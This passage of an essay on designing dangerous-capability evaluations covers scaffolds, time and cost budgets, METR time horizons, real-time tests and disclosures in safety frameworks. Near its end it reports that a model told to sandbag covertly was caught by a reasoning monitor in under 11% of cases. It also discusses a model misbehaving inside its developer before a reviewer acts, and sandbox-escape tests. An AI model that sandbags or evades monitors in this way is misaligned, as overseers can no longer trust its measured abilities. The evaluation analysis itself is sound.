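That was true at the start of a game but not during it. A person who tries a key, sees a block rotate and suspects that the rotation controls the colour still remembers that suspicion on the next move. Under the standard scaffold, a model kept it only if it had written it in its reply. A human tester in the same position would forget their reasoning after every move and have only a short note and recent screenshots to work from.

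OpenAI found that the scaffold began dropping old messages at 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the message history could hold at most 42 boards, while a single level of a public game takes people about 50 moves.

A minimal interface gives the system as little as possible, while a human-like interface gives it what a person would have. Both can leave out an external tool such as a code interpreter, because the human testers didn't have one either. They differ on memory, which people already have but a language model has only if the scaffold supplies it. ARC Prize left out special features so that nobody would get unusual help, but this also left out the memory that every human player had.

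Under the standard scaffold, the model had one advantage over the human testers because it could write notes and they had no scratch pad. Those notes evidently didn't replace the lost reasoning, although Astra's were unusually precise. Astra invented a compact notation for object positions, what the controls did and its planned moves.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize warns that these results describe the model and its tools together, because people had no such tools. The warning is fair, and results from the standard scaffold need a similar one, because that scaffold puts the model at a disadvantage relative to people. Of the three, the Provider Adapter is closest to the conditions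 people played under, but some differences remain. For example, people looked at a coloured screen and had at most 30 minutes per game, while OpenAI's account describes a model that receives each board as text.

### Two scaffolds for two questions

ARC Prize defends keeping both scaffolds on the grounds that they measure different things. The standard scaffold compares models from all developers through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize adds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, since those conditions provide all the information a player needs.

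A common interface is useful for ranking models, for the same reasons that led McFadyen and colleagues to use one, but it doesn't necessarily handicap every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so discarding that reasoning may hurt them more than it would hurt a model that does most of its working in its replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a dispute over whether the July tests had used an older OpenAI-style connection that lacked features Claude's connection already offered. If so, the two companies' models were not tested through the same interface.

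Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. He still ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark, but he considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He conceded that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. This rule is better than banning all help because it allows memory but still excludes knowledge of the games, which would spoil the test.

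The claim about a future general intelligence is less convincing. A person with severe amnesia might fail these games and still reason well about what is in front of them. Winning despite losing its earlier reasoning would be impressive for a model, but a model that fails under that condition may still be able to learn a new game.

### What the lower score would have told a tester

Suppose a tester wants to know whether Astra could learn to operate an unfamiliar industrial control system without a manual, and uses games like these as a harmless stand-in. The tester sets the danger threshold at 80% and has only the standard scaffold. Astra scores below the threshold at all six levels of reasoning effort, even though it scores above it at all six with the Provider Adapter.

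The tester could do a good deal of careful work and still get the wrong answer. Raising the reasoning effort is a normal form of elicitation, and here it helps: the score climbs from 17.5% to 62.7%. But the last increase adds only 3.4 points, so it looks as if the model is close to its limit. Reading the logs might make matters worse. A model that has lost its reasoning and a model that can't carry a lesson from one level to the next may behave in much the same way. ARC Prize's study of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 found failures of that second kind and didn't mention memory as a possible cause. (The models may well have been at fault too. Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%.)

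An attacker would not have to accept the restriction, because the Provider Adapter relies on documented settings that any paying customer can switch on, and even a novice could benefit from them. The standard scaffold therefore matches neither a person's limits nor an attacker's. It doesn't save the tester money either, since Astra's best run with the adapter cost 28% less than its best run without it.

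In the standard results, a model did better with its reasoning switched off than with it set to low, and a run at low effort cost more than one at maximum effort. Both results are unusual, and either would be a good reason to check exactly what the scaffold sends the model on each turn. OpenAI found the problem in July by doing roughly that, after noticing that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics could hardly play simple puzzle games.

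## How to set time limits when humans and AI work at different speeds

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't limit how long a model can think, so its scores don't reflect the difference in speed between people and machines. Most dangerous capability evaluations need to account for that difference because real attacks take time and cost money. A tester who wants to give a person and an AI system the same budget first has to decide whether to match clock time, money or the number of actions. The tester could also set no limit for the AI and measure a task's difficulty by the hours a person needs to complete it.

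Suppose the task is to find a flaw in a program and write a working attack on it. A human expert and two hypothetical models, F and G, can all do it given enough time. Model F is fast because it runs many copies of itself at once, while model G is slow but cheap to run.

| | Expert | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 8 hours | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Cost | $800 | $1,500 | $60 |
| Commands | 150 | 2,000 | 400 |

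With a four-hour limit, only F finishes. With a $500 limit, only G does, and with a 200-command limit, only the expert does. With no limit on the AI, both models finish and get credit for a task that takes an expert eight hours, so this rule doesn't separate them. The size of each limit also matters, because a ten-hour limit would let both F and the expert finish.

Each limit fits a different situation. Model F is the threat if the software's maker will fix the flaw in four hours, and model G is the threat if the attacker has only $500. If an alarm goes off after 200 commands, the human expert is more dangerous than either model. A patient attacker with plenty of money could use any of them. The tester should therefore choose the limit that would stop a real attacker, even if it seems unfair to one side.

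All three limits are also harder to apply than they look. A model can put a hundred commands in one script, which may count as a single action. Costs change whenever a provider changes its prices, and how much a model can do in F's one hour depends on how fast the provider's servers are.

### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, used equal clock time. It has seven difficult tasks in machine learning research. According to Stanford HAI, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. (The 32 hours combined several attempts, because a single human session lasted about eight.)

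The ratio of AI to human scores therefore fell from 4 to 0.5 when only the time limit changed. This is probably because a person spends much of the first two hours understanding the problem, while an AI agent can start trying solutions within minutes. The person then keeps improving for longer. Both sides had equal time, but which one scored higher depended on whether the limit was two hours or 32.

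These results are for agents from 2024, and newer models can do much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Progress is less clear on research that needs judgement. METR's November 2026 update included a task in which models design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

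There is also evidence from real research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

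### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon follows the fourth rule and measures difficulty in human hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. Skilled people first make timed attempts at each task. The task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed, one in two hours and the other in eight, t is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.

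An AI agent then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR marks each run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Each agent has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

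The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p. METR (2026) writes it as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h(1/4)^(1/β). In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the model should succeed on about 80% of eight-hour tasks. Success on RE-Bench's tasks means matching the average human score after about eight hours, so such a model would now usually match the experts at eight hours, when the 2024 agents were losing their lead.

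A time horizon is not the time the AI takes. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and need to look up less. A model with a four-hour horizon might therefore finish a four-hour task in 40 minutes, and its horizon would be the same if it took four days, as long as it stayed within METR's limits on time and tokens. (As AISI's capped cyber results showed, a low token limit can shorten the measured horizon.)

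The horizon also doesn't measure how much work a model can do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This makes sense as a measure of difficulty, but it leaves out part of the danger. A model with a one-hour horizon could search a thousand programs for simple flaws overnight if somebody ran enough copies.

Finally, a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the attack that worries a tester is one the model always completes, the average greatly understates the risk.

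### Whose hours?

The human times depend on who the testers were and how long they had. METR discards failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. On the longer tasks, only 286 of the 558 human attempts Kwa's team recorded succeeded.

Discarding failed human attempts can make a task look shorter than it is. Suppose three people would need 3, 6 and 12 hours, but the tester stops everyone after 8. The third person fails, so the task's length is estimated as the geometric mean of the other two times, √(3 × 6) = 4.2 hours. Without the time limit, it would be ∛(3 × 6 × 12) = 6 hours. A model that solves such tasks half the time would then get a horizon of 4.2 hours instead of 6. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for failed human attempts and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

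The choice of testers can instead make human times too long. METR's testers are professionals with about five years of experience on average, but they come to each task without knowing the project, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert doing similar work in an ordinary job. When Kwa and colleagues used real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor ten hours could therefore take a maintainer between about half an hour and two hours.

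The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A ten-hour horizon is therefore closer to ten hours of work by a skilled person new to the system. That is a reasonable comparison for an outside attacker who has never seen the network, but it would overstate the model's ability compared with an insider who already knows it.

ErnestScribbler also estimates that an error as large as the usual spread between testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, but a safety threshold such as 10 hours depends on a single horizon. The trend may still have a bias that hasn't been tested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people,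 long tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would look slower.

### Horizons longer than a working day

Time horizons have grown so fast that it is hard for human testing to keep up. Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, and Faisal reports about 3.6 months (110 days) from the November update.

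METR's tasks stopped giving reliable results at 16 hours, but the uncertainty was already large below that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to three things: the set had few very long tasks, people had often guessed how long these take humans instead of measuring it, and the model could already do nearly all the tasks.

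Measuring long tasks properly would take a great many hours of human testing. The 2025 study used 2,529 hours, which would cover only 63 attempts at 40-hour tasks. If half of those attempts failed, METR would have about 32 completion times for the whole set. The update by Kinniment and colleagues adds much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. An expert's estimate may be good enough for a trend line, but it is a weak basis for deciding that a model is just under a threshold.

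Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

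Results on METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks may not carry over to ordinary work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Extrapolation may account for some of this gap, and the companies' tasks were quite different from METR's. But an attack on a real network is probably messier than a METR task too.

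### When the world doesn't wait

These rules all concern the total budget for a task, but latency can matter even when that budget is generous. A turn-based test pauses while the model thinks. A real-time test advances at fixed intervals, and if the model has no action ready, the program applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used this second design for three simple games. It compared a "planning" agent, which could reason for several steps of the game before acting, with a "reactive" agent, which had to answer within one step. As time pressure rose, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1. In Snake, for example, it crashed into a wall because it had worked out a good plan for a position the snake had already left.

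Time pressure didn't lower the reactive agent's score, but the score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions of the games to 0.15 on the hard ones because the agent didn't plan far enough ahead. Cutting off a reasoning model at the deadline worked even worse, since the model usually had no move ready.

The time pressure in these games was mild by human standards. Even at the highest pressure, the game advanced once for every 4,000 tokens the model wrote, which is more than a minute per move at a fairly typical speed of 64 tokens per second. The DeepSeek models in this experiment are now old, but *Realtime-Bench* found a similar problem in 2026 with much better models.

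*Realtime-Bench* has 50 game and web tasks, such as winning a live auction, and runs them with three clocks. The paused clock stops the task while the model thinks, the wall clock lets the task continue during that time, and the Token Clock advances the task one second for every 64 tokens. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the Token Clock and 14% on the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed 70% on the paused clock, but 34% on the Token Clock and 24% on the wall clock.

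For Opus 5, 40 of the 56 lost points remained lost at a standard speed of 64 tokens per second, and the other 16 were lost because actual delays were longer than that speed implies. Faster servers would recover some points from both groups. With low reasoning effort, Opus 5 completed 30% of tasks when timed at 32 tokens per second and 44% when timed at 64. Better hardware can therefore make a real-time score out of date, even if the model stays the same.

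More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock stopped for them, but had mixed effects when it didn't. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score from 42% to 58% on the paused clock, but lowered it from 16% to 8% on the wall clock. Kimi-K3 improved with extra reasoning even on the Token Clock, from 24% to 36%. In one game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini noted the limit but kept checking its coordinates and answered after 12.5 seconds.

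Training explains part of this weakness. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Snake and Frogger. A version trained only in games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure, and scored 0.02 on Snake at the fastest setting. Training in games that kept running as it reasoned raised that score to 0.55. The researchers raised it to 0.85 by also showing the model new observations while it was reasoning and gradually increasing the game speed. This last version scored 0.60 on a Snake task it hadn't trained on.

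A model may therefore fail a real-time test because of under-elicitation, meaning that it could act in time but has never had to. Wen and colleagues got a large improvement without any training by running a quick model alongside a slow one and giving the quick model the slow one's unfinished reasoning. Under the highest time pressure, this pair scored 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the planning agent.

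### What turn-based tests hide

A turn-based test overstates how capable slow systems are, as the drop from 70% to 14% shows. It also gives fast systems no credit for their speed, since an agent that answers in one second scores the same as one that gives the same answer after ten minutes.

Both errors show up when people take the same real-time tests. In *Realtime-Bench*'s games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%, probably because Astra could take in long, unfamiliar instructions much faster. With no clock, people would presumably have done far better on the web tasks and agents far better in the games, so a turn-based test would have hidden people's advantage in the games and Astra's on the web tasks.

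### When latency should count

Latency belongs in a dangerous capability evaluation if a defender's reaction can decide the outcome. Suppose an intrusion sets off an alarm and the security team disconnects the affected machine 15 minutes later. A model can attack with low or high reasoning effort:

| Effort | Steps | Time per step | Total time | Success if nobody responds | Success against the team |
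|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 10 seconds | 6 min 40 s | 50% | 50% |
| High | 30 | 60 seconds | 30 min | 80% | 0% |

A turn-based test at high effort would give 80%, which is too high for this network. A real-time test at high effort would give zero, which is worse, because the tester would clear a model that can succeed half the time. The tester needs to test in real time and search for the effort level that succeeds most often. The tester should also report the model's speed, because on servers three times as fast, the high-effort attack would take ten minutes and succeed 80% of the time against the same team.

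The same reasoning applies to a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it, if the safeguard is a person who reviews alerts. The danger then depends on whether the model can do serious damage before that person acts. Telephone fraud also has a time limit, because a long silence before each reply would make the victim suspicious.

Evaluations should not penalize a model for being slow when an attacker could wait. Someone who looks for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program, or plans a laboratory procedure, can let the model think for a week without alerting anyone. A time limit on each action would cause failures that such an attacker would never face. Waiting can also help an intruder inside a network, since a burst of rapid commands may be easier to notice than a few each day.

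In many attacks, the attacker prepares without time pressure and then has to act quickly once the defenders can see what is happening. A slow model may still act quickly enough by running a program it wrote in advance. Wen and colleagues tested this approach in three games by having a model write code that chose the moves. The code did better than choosing moves directly in the game that a simple algorithm could solve, but worse in the other two. A realistic test should therefore start the clock only at the first action a defender could detect, and should let the model run programs it wrote beforehand.

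Testers can't get the same information from the timestamps of a test without defenders, such as Zero Energy, because the model has no reason to hurry.

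## What testing rules require and the case for reporting several settings

The right time limit, budget or defender for a test depends on the threat, which leaves testers a lot of choice. Developers mostly test their own models, and they benefit if the result allows a release. The main rules that could narrow this choice are the safety frameworks companies write for themselves and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. These rules give some detail on which dangers to consider and how hard to look for a model's abilities, but they generally don't set budgets or numbers of attempts.

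### What the rules ask for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) asks for both maximal and realistic assessment, but at different steps. OpenAI first runs evaluations to measure "the full extent of model capabilities". It then judges how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", taking its safeguards into account. OpenAI could therefore release a model that did very well on a hacking test with its safeguards off, if those safeguards made serious misuse unlikely enough.

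OpenAI's thresholds specify who uses the model and sometimes what tools the model has. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It can reach "Critical" by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In cybersecurity, one version of "Critical" refers to a "tool-augmented model" that works without human intervention.

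None of these thresholds includes a budget, so a model that can break into hardened systems for $100 and one that needs $10 million could both meet the same one. Elsewhere in the framework, though, OpenAI does consider cost, and closely tracks a type of harm only if existing tools couldn't already cause it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. If a model sandbags, meaning it underperforms on purpose, OpenAI proposes finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or using "a conservative upper bound". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, partly to reflect the environments in which future models operate.

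Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version matched capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. In the versions in force during 2025, Anthropic told testers to use models without safety training, since attackers might get round refusals or steal the weights, and to consider the scaffolds, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter on Risk Reports, with sections on their contents, redactions and external review.

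The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use alert thresholds to build a safety margin into the timing of tests. A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach a dangerous level before the next round of evaluations. Google DeepMind also aims to give the model suitable scaffolding, so that the test covers systems people are likely to build with the model.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks for both maximal and realistic testing in the same passage. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimize the risk of under-elicitation. They also agree to match what realistic misusers could get from the model and to test it with the tools and scaffolding expected in normal use. Their safety margins have to allow for possible under-elicitation.

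These demands conflict if a developer runs only one test. In the earlier example of an attack on a network, a novice succeeded 2% of the time and a state with a private scaffold succeeded 70% of the time. A test that measures the 70% rate keeps under-elicitation low but doesn't match the novice, while one that measures the 2% rate matches the novice but leaves much of the model's capability unmeasured. A developer can meet both demands by running both tests, or by treating the attacker's level as a minimum and going beyond it.

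Developers also need more than one setting because the three common kinds of assessment described by the Frontier Model Forum have different requirements. The first compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, so the developer must test both in the same settings. The second checks whether the model lacks a skill that an attack depends on, so the developer must search thoroughly for that skill. The third simulates a large part of an attack, for instance by having novices attempt it with and without the model, so the conditions must be realistic.

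### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, shows how one company applied its framework. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on capability and warns that longer runs, further training or other scaffolds could reveal more. The table compares the settings given in the card's written descriptions of the cyber tests with others a reader would need.

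| Test | Settings stated | Settings missing |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | Five attempts per flaw, with the results combined | Token cap |
| ExploitGym (a similar, larger set) | No internet, no limit on clock time, results by tokens used | Size of the token cap |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without source code) | One attempt and best of four, with tokens added up over all four | Token cap |
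| Sandbox Bench (escaping from restricted software) | 22 targets, source code supplied | Attempts and token cap |
| Attacks on a real browser and operating system | Codex scaffold, "Ultra" reasoning effort, web access, up to 64 helper agents | Number of runs and cost |

For the last row, OpenAI also gives the times. Astra attacked the browser successfully after 29 hours, but experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. The experts supervised for safety but could not give it ideas. This comes close to testing the model's maximum capability, and because Astra succeeded, the missing details hardly affect the conclusion that it is dangerous. They matter more for judging which attackers have the resources to do the same.

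In a safeguards note accompanying the cyber charts in its earlier announcement, OpenAI explained that the results reflected the access it gives approved security users, not the default configuration.

The number of attempts can greatly change a result. In a set of ten long hacking tasks run by Irregular, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Whether a model ever solves a task is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the average success rate is more relevant to one who has a single chance.

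In one biology test, whether Astra crossed the threshold depended on how refusals were scored. OpenAI asked 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and set an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, which rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes. These responses therefore made up 26.67% of the total, and leaving them out, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 63.33/73.33, or about 86%.

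Astra is below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it under either of the other rules. OpenAI published both of its figures and used the higher one, which is the cautious choice. For some of its harder biology tests, it also ran a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse. That version didn't always do better. In one test of protein function, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40, so OpenAI reported 0.40.

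The report is weakest on AI self-improvement. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the High level, a negative finding that better elicitation could overturn. In one test, the model has to improve a small AI system using one specialised processor, and OpenAI cut the time limit from ten hours to five. The shorter limit may save money, but the actor that matters here is OpenAI itself, which has far more computing power and time than the test allows.

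In another test, OpenAI uses a special scaffold with extra computing power to generate strong solutions to machine learning problems. It then runs models without that scaffold and ranks their solutions against the strong ones. The ranking helps compare models, but a danger assessment also needs Astra's score with the special scaffold, which OpenAI's description of the test doesn't include.

The report also shows how hard it is to follow the framework's advice on sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show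 that it sandbags on its own. But if a model's reasoning shows no sign of sandbagging, that is only weak evidence that a low score reflects its actual ability. Counting refusals as successes also doesn't correct for wrong answers given on purpose.

### What published papers leave out

Academic papers usually disclose much less. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It compared the models on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. This shortfall is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

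The typical gap may be smaller than that. Most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the lag, or researchers who report their dates also tend to choose better models.

Separate evidence shows that many papers don't report their test settings. Of the 4,766 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor had in full text, only 18.4% stated when the evaluation took place. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular models tested. An AI model classified the papers, and the researchers checked its classifications against those of other AI models on a sample of 150, so individual classifications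 may be wrong.

Few of these papers are dangerous capability evaluations, but policymakers may still rely on them to judge what AI can do. A paper reporting that AI can't solve laboratory problems may have tested a small model with its reasoning off and no tools. Each of these choices might lower the score only a little, but Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such losses could compound. If nine limits each reduce a model's performance by 5%, and their effects are independent, 63% of the performance remains (0.95⁹). At 10% each, 39% remains. A score could therefore fall well below a danger threshold even if each limit looks reasonable.

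### Why one setting isn't enough

The fourth proposal is to test a model under several budgets and interfaces and publish every score with its settings. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of computing power, especially where safety or policy depends on the result. ARC Prize's experience with Astra is a good argument for also reporting results across scaffolds, since the model's score was mediocre with one and nearly perfect with another.

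The main argument for reporting several settings is that people use the same evaluation to make different decisions. The staff who protect a model's weights, the team that designs account checks and a hospital defending its network each worry about a different attacker. A score from a single setting can match the conditions of at most one of them, and the others have to guess how it would change under theirs.

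Several scores can also give information that a single score can't, such as how much protection the safeguards add. An odd pattern among them can reveal a fault in the test, as it could have with Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Finally, results at several settings stay useful for longer than a single score. If the price of running a model halves, a reader can use a curve of scores at different budgets to look up what an attacker could now afford, without waiting for somebody to repeat the test.

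Reporting several settings doesn't replace elicitation. A developer could publish results at ten budgets, but if the scaffold lacked a necessary tool in all of them, every result would understate the model's capability. The results need to include at least one serious attempt to find the model's maximum and at least one realistic setting for each attacker the developer is worried about.

### One threshold and three attackers

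As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer will restrict a model if it takes over a test network in at least 50% of attempts. The model succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of $10 per attempt, 30% with $100 and 55% with $1,000. A novice can afford $10 per attempt, a criminal group $100 and a state $1,000.

The developer releases the model without restrictions if the tester uses only the $100 budget and reports 30%, but restricts it if the tester uses the $1,000 budget and reports 55%. The decision depends just as much on the rule's wording, because the model is over the threshold under a rule about its full capability but 20 points below it under a rule about criminal groups.

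The developer also needs a margin because it won't test the model again for a year, and in that time lower prices and better public scaffolds will make each dollar go further. On this curve, multiplying the budget by m adds 25 × log₁₀ m points, so a fourfold increase adds about 15 points, an eightfold increase about 23, and a tenfold increase 25.

| Attacker | Budget per attempt | Success now | If a dollar goes 4 times as far | If a dollar goes 8 times as far |
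|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | $10 | 5% | 20% | 28% |
| Criminal group | $100 | 30% | 45% | 53% |
| State | $1,000 | 55% | 70% | 78% |

The criminal group stays below the threshold with a fourfold margin but crosses it with an eightfold margin. The break-even point is 10^(20/25), or about 6.3. If it seems plausible that a dollar will go 6.3 times as far before the next test, the developer should apply the restrictions now or test again sooner. The state's figures in the last two columns extend the curve beyond the highest budget tested, so the developer should check them with larger runs.

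The margin also has to allow for chance. If the 30% comes from 12 successes in 40 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 18% to 45%. Adding even a twofold margin (7.5 points) to 45% takes the criminal group over the threshold. More runs would narrow the interval and might keep the developer from restricting a model unnecessarily.

The rule also has to specify the number of attempts, because the novice would be rated harmless on a single attempt but not over a whole campaign. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, 14 of them give a 51% chance of at least one success, at a total cost of $140.

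The developer can match its precautions to the attackers because it has all these results, not just a single score of 30% or 55%. It should protect the weights against theft by states immediately. Unless the tests show that the safeguards would stop a criminal group, it should also strengthen refusals and account checks before the group's success rate reaches 50%. It should limit how often one account can try, because repeated attempts are the novice's best chance.

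### Objections

Testing every combination of settings would be very expensive. Five settings with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. ARC Prize's 12 Astra runs on the semi-private games cost about $359,000 in total, according to its figures.

Testers don't need to run every combination, though. One set of high-budget runs can supply the whole budget curve. A tester can then vary the other settings one at a time from a basic set-up, which takes 11 set-ups instead of 243. This can miss settings that matter only in combination, so the tester should add a few combinations that a real attacker would probably use. ARC Prize's best runs with the two scaffolds cost about $45,000 in total, and those two results alone would have revealed most of the problem.

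A developer can also save thorough testing for the models that need it. The Frontier Model Forum describes running part of a benchmark first, then the rest if the early results come close to a level of concern. OpenAI similarly combines cheap, frequent tests with occasional deeper ones. Thorough testing is easier to justify near a threshold, where a wrong answer is most likely. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for misbehaviour uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

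A rule can turn many results into one decision. This answers another objection, that a rule needs one number because a company must either release a model or not. For example, the rule could require restrictions if any listed attacker reaches 50% after the margin. OpenAI already did something similar when it treated Astra as High in biology because results on three of its four tests of laboratory knowledge were above their indicative thresholds. But the developer must write the rule before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the model passes.

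The most serious problem with reporting several settings is the temptation to report selectively. A developer with ten results can show customers the highest and regulators the lowest, and both figures will be accurate. People also tend to repeat a headline figure without its settings, even when they don't intend to mislead. ARC Prize promised in September to label the two test conditions clearly on its leaderboard, yet its results page still mixed them.

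A developer that publishes only one result can still choose a flattering setting, and nobody else sees the alternatives. It would be better for developers to choose the settings and the main result they will report before testing, publish every test they run, and base any safety claim on the highest score a relevant attacker could reach. Regulators could also check that if a developer advertises what its model can do with a certain scaffold or budget, its safety tests include that scaffold or budget.

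Disclosure itself doesn't have to take much work. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. When a test begins, the tester already knows many of the settings they want reported, such as the exact model, the date, the reasoning mode, the tools and the scaffold.

The remaining objection is that detailed results could help attackers. They could use a working scaffold to break into networks and a cost curve to decide how much to spend on each attempt. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, the detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because some systems might still be vulnerable.

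Most of what a reader needs is much less sensitive. Knowing that a test allowed 50 million tokens, ten attempts and a command line, with safeguards off, hardly helps anyone carry out an attack. An attacker could also find the smallest budget that works by trial and error. Developers can publish these settings and give the prompts, scaffold code and full logs only to government testers and outside reviewers. But this works only if the reviewers can explain their conclusions in public. METR could not fully do so in its review of Anthropic's research because of the company's redactions.
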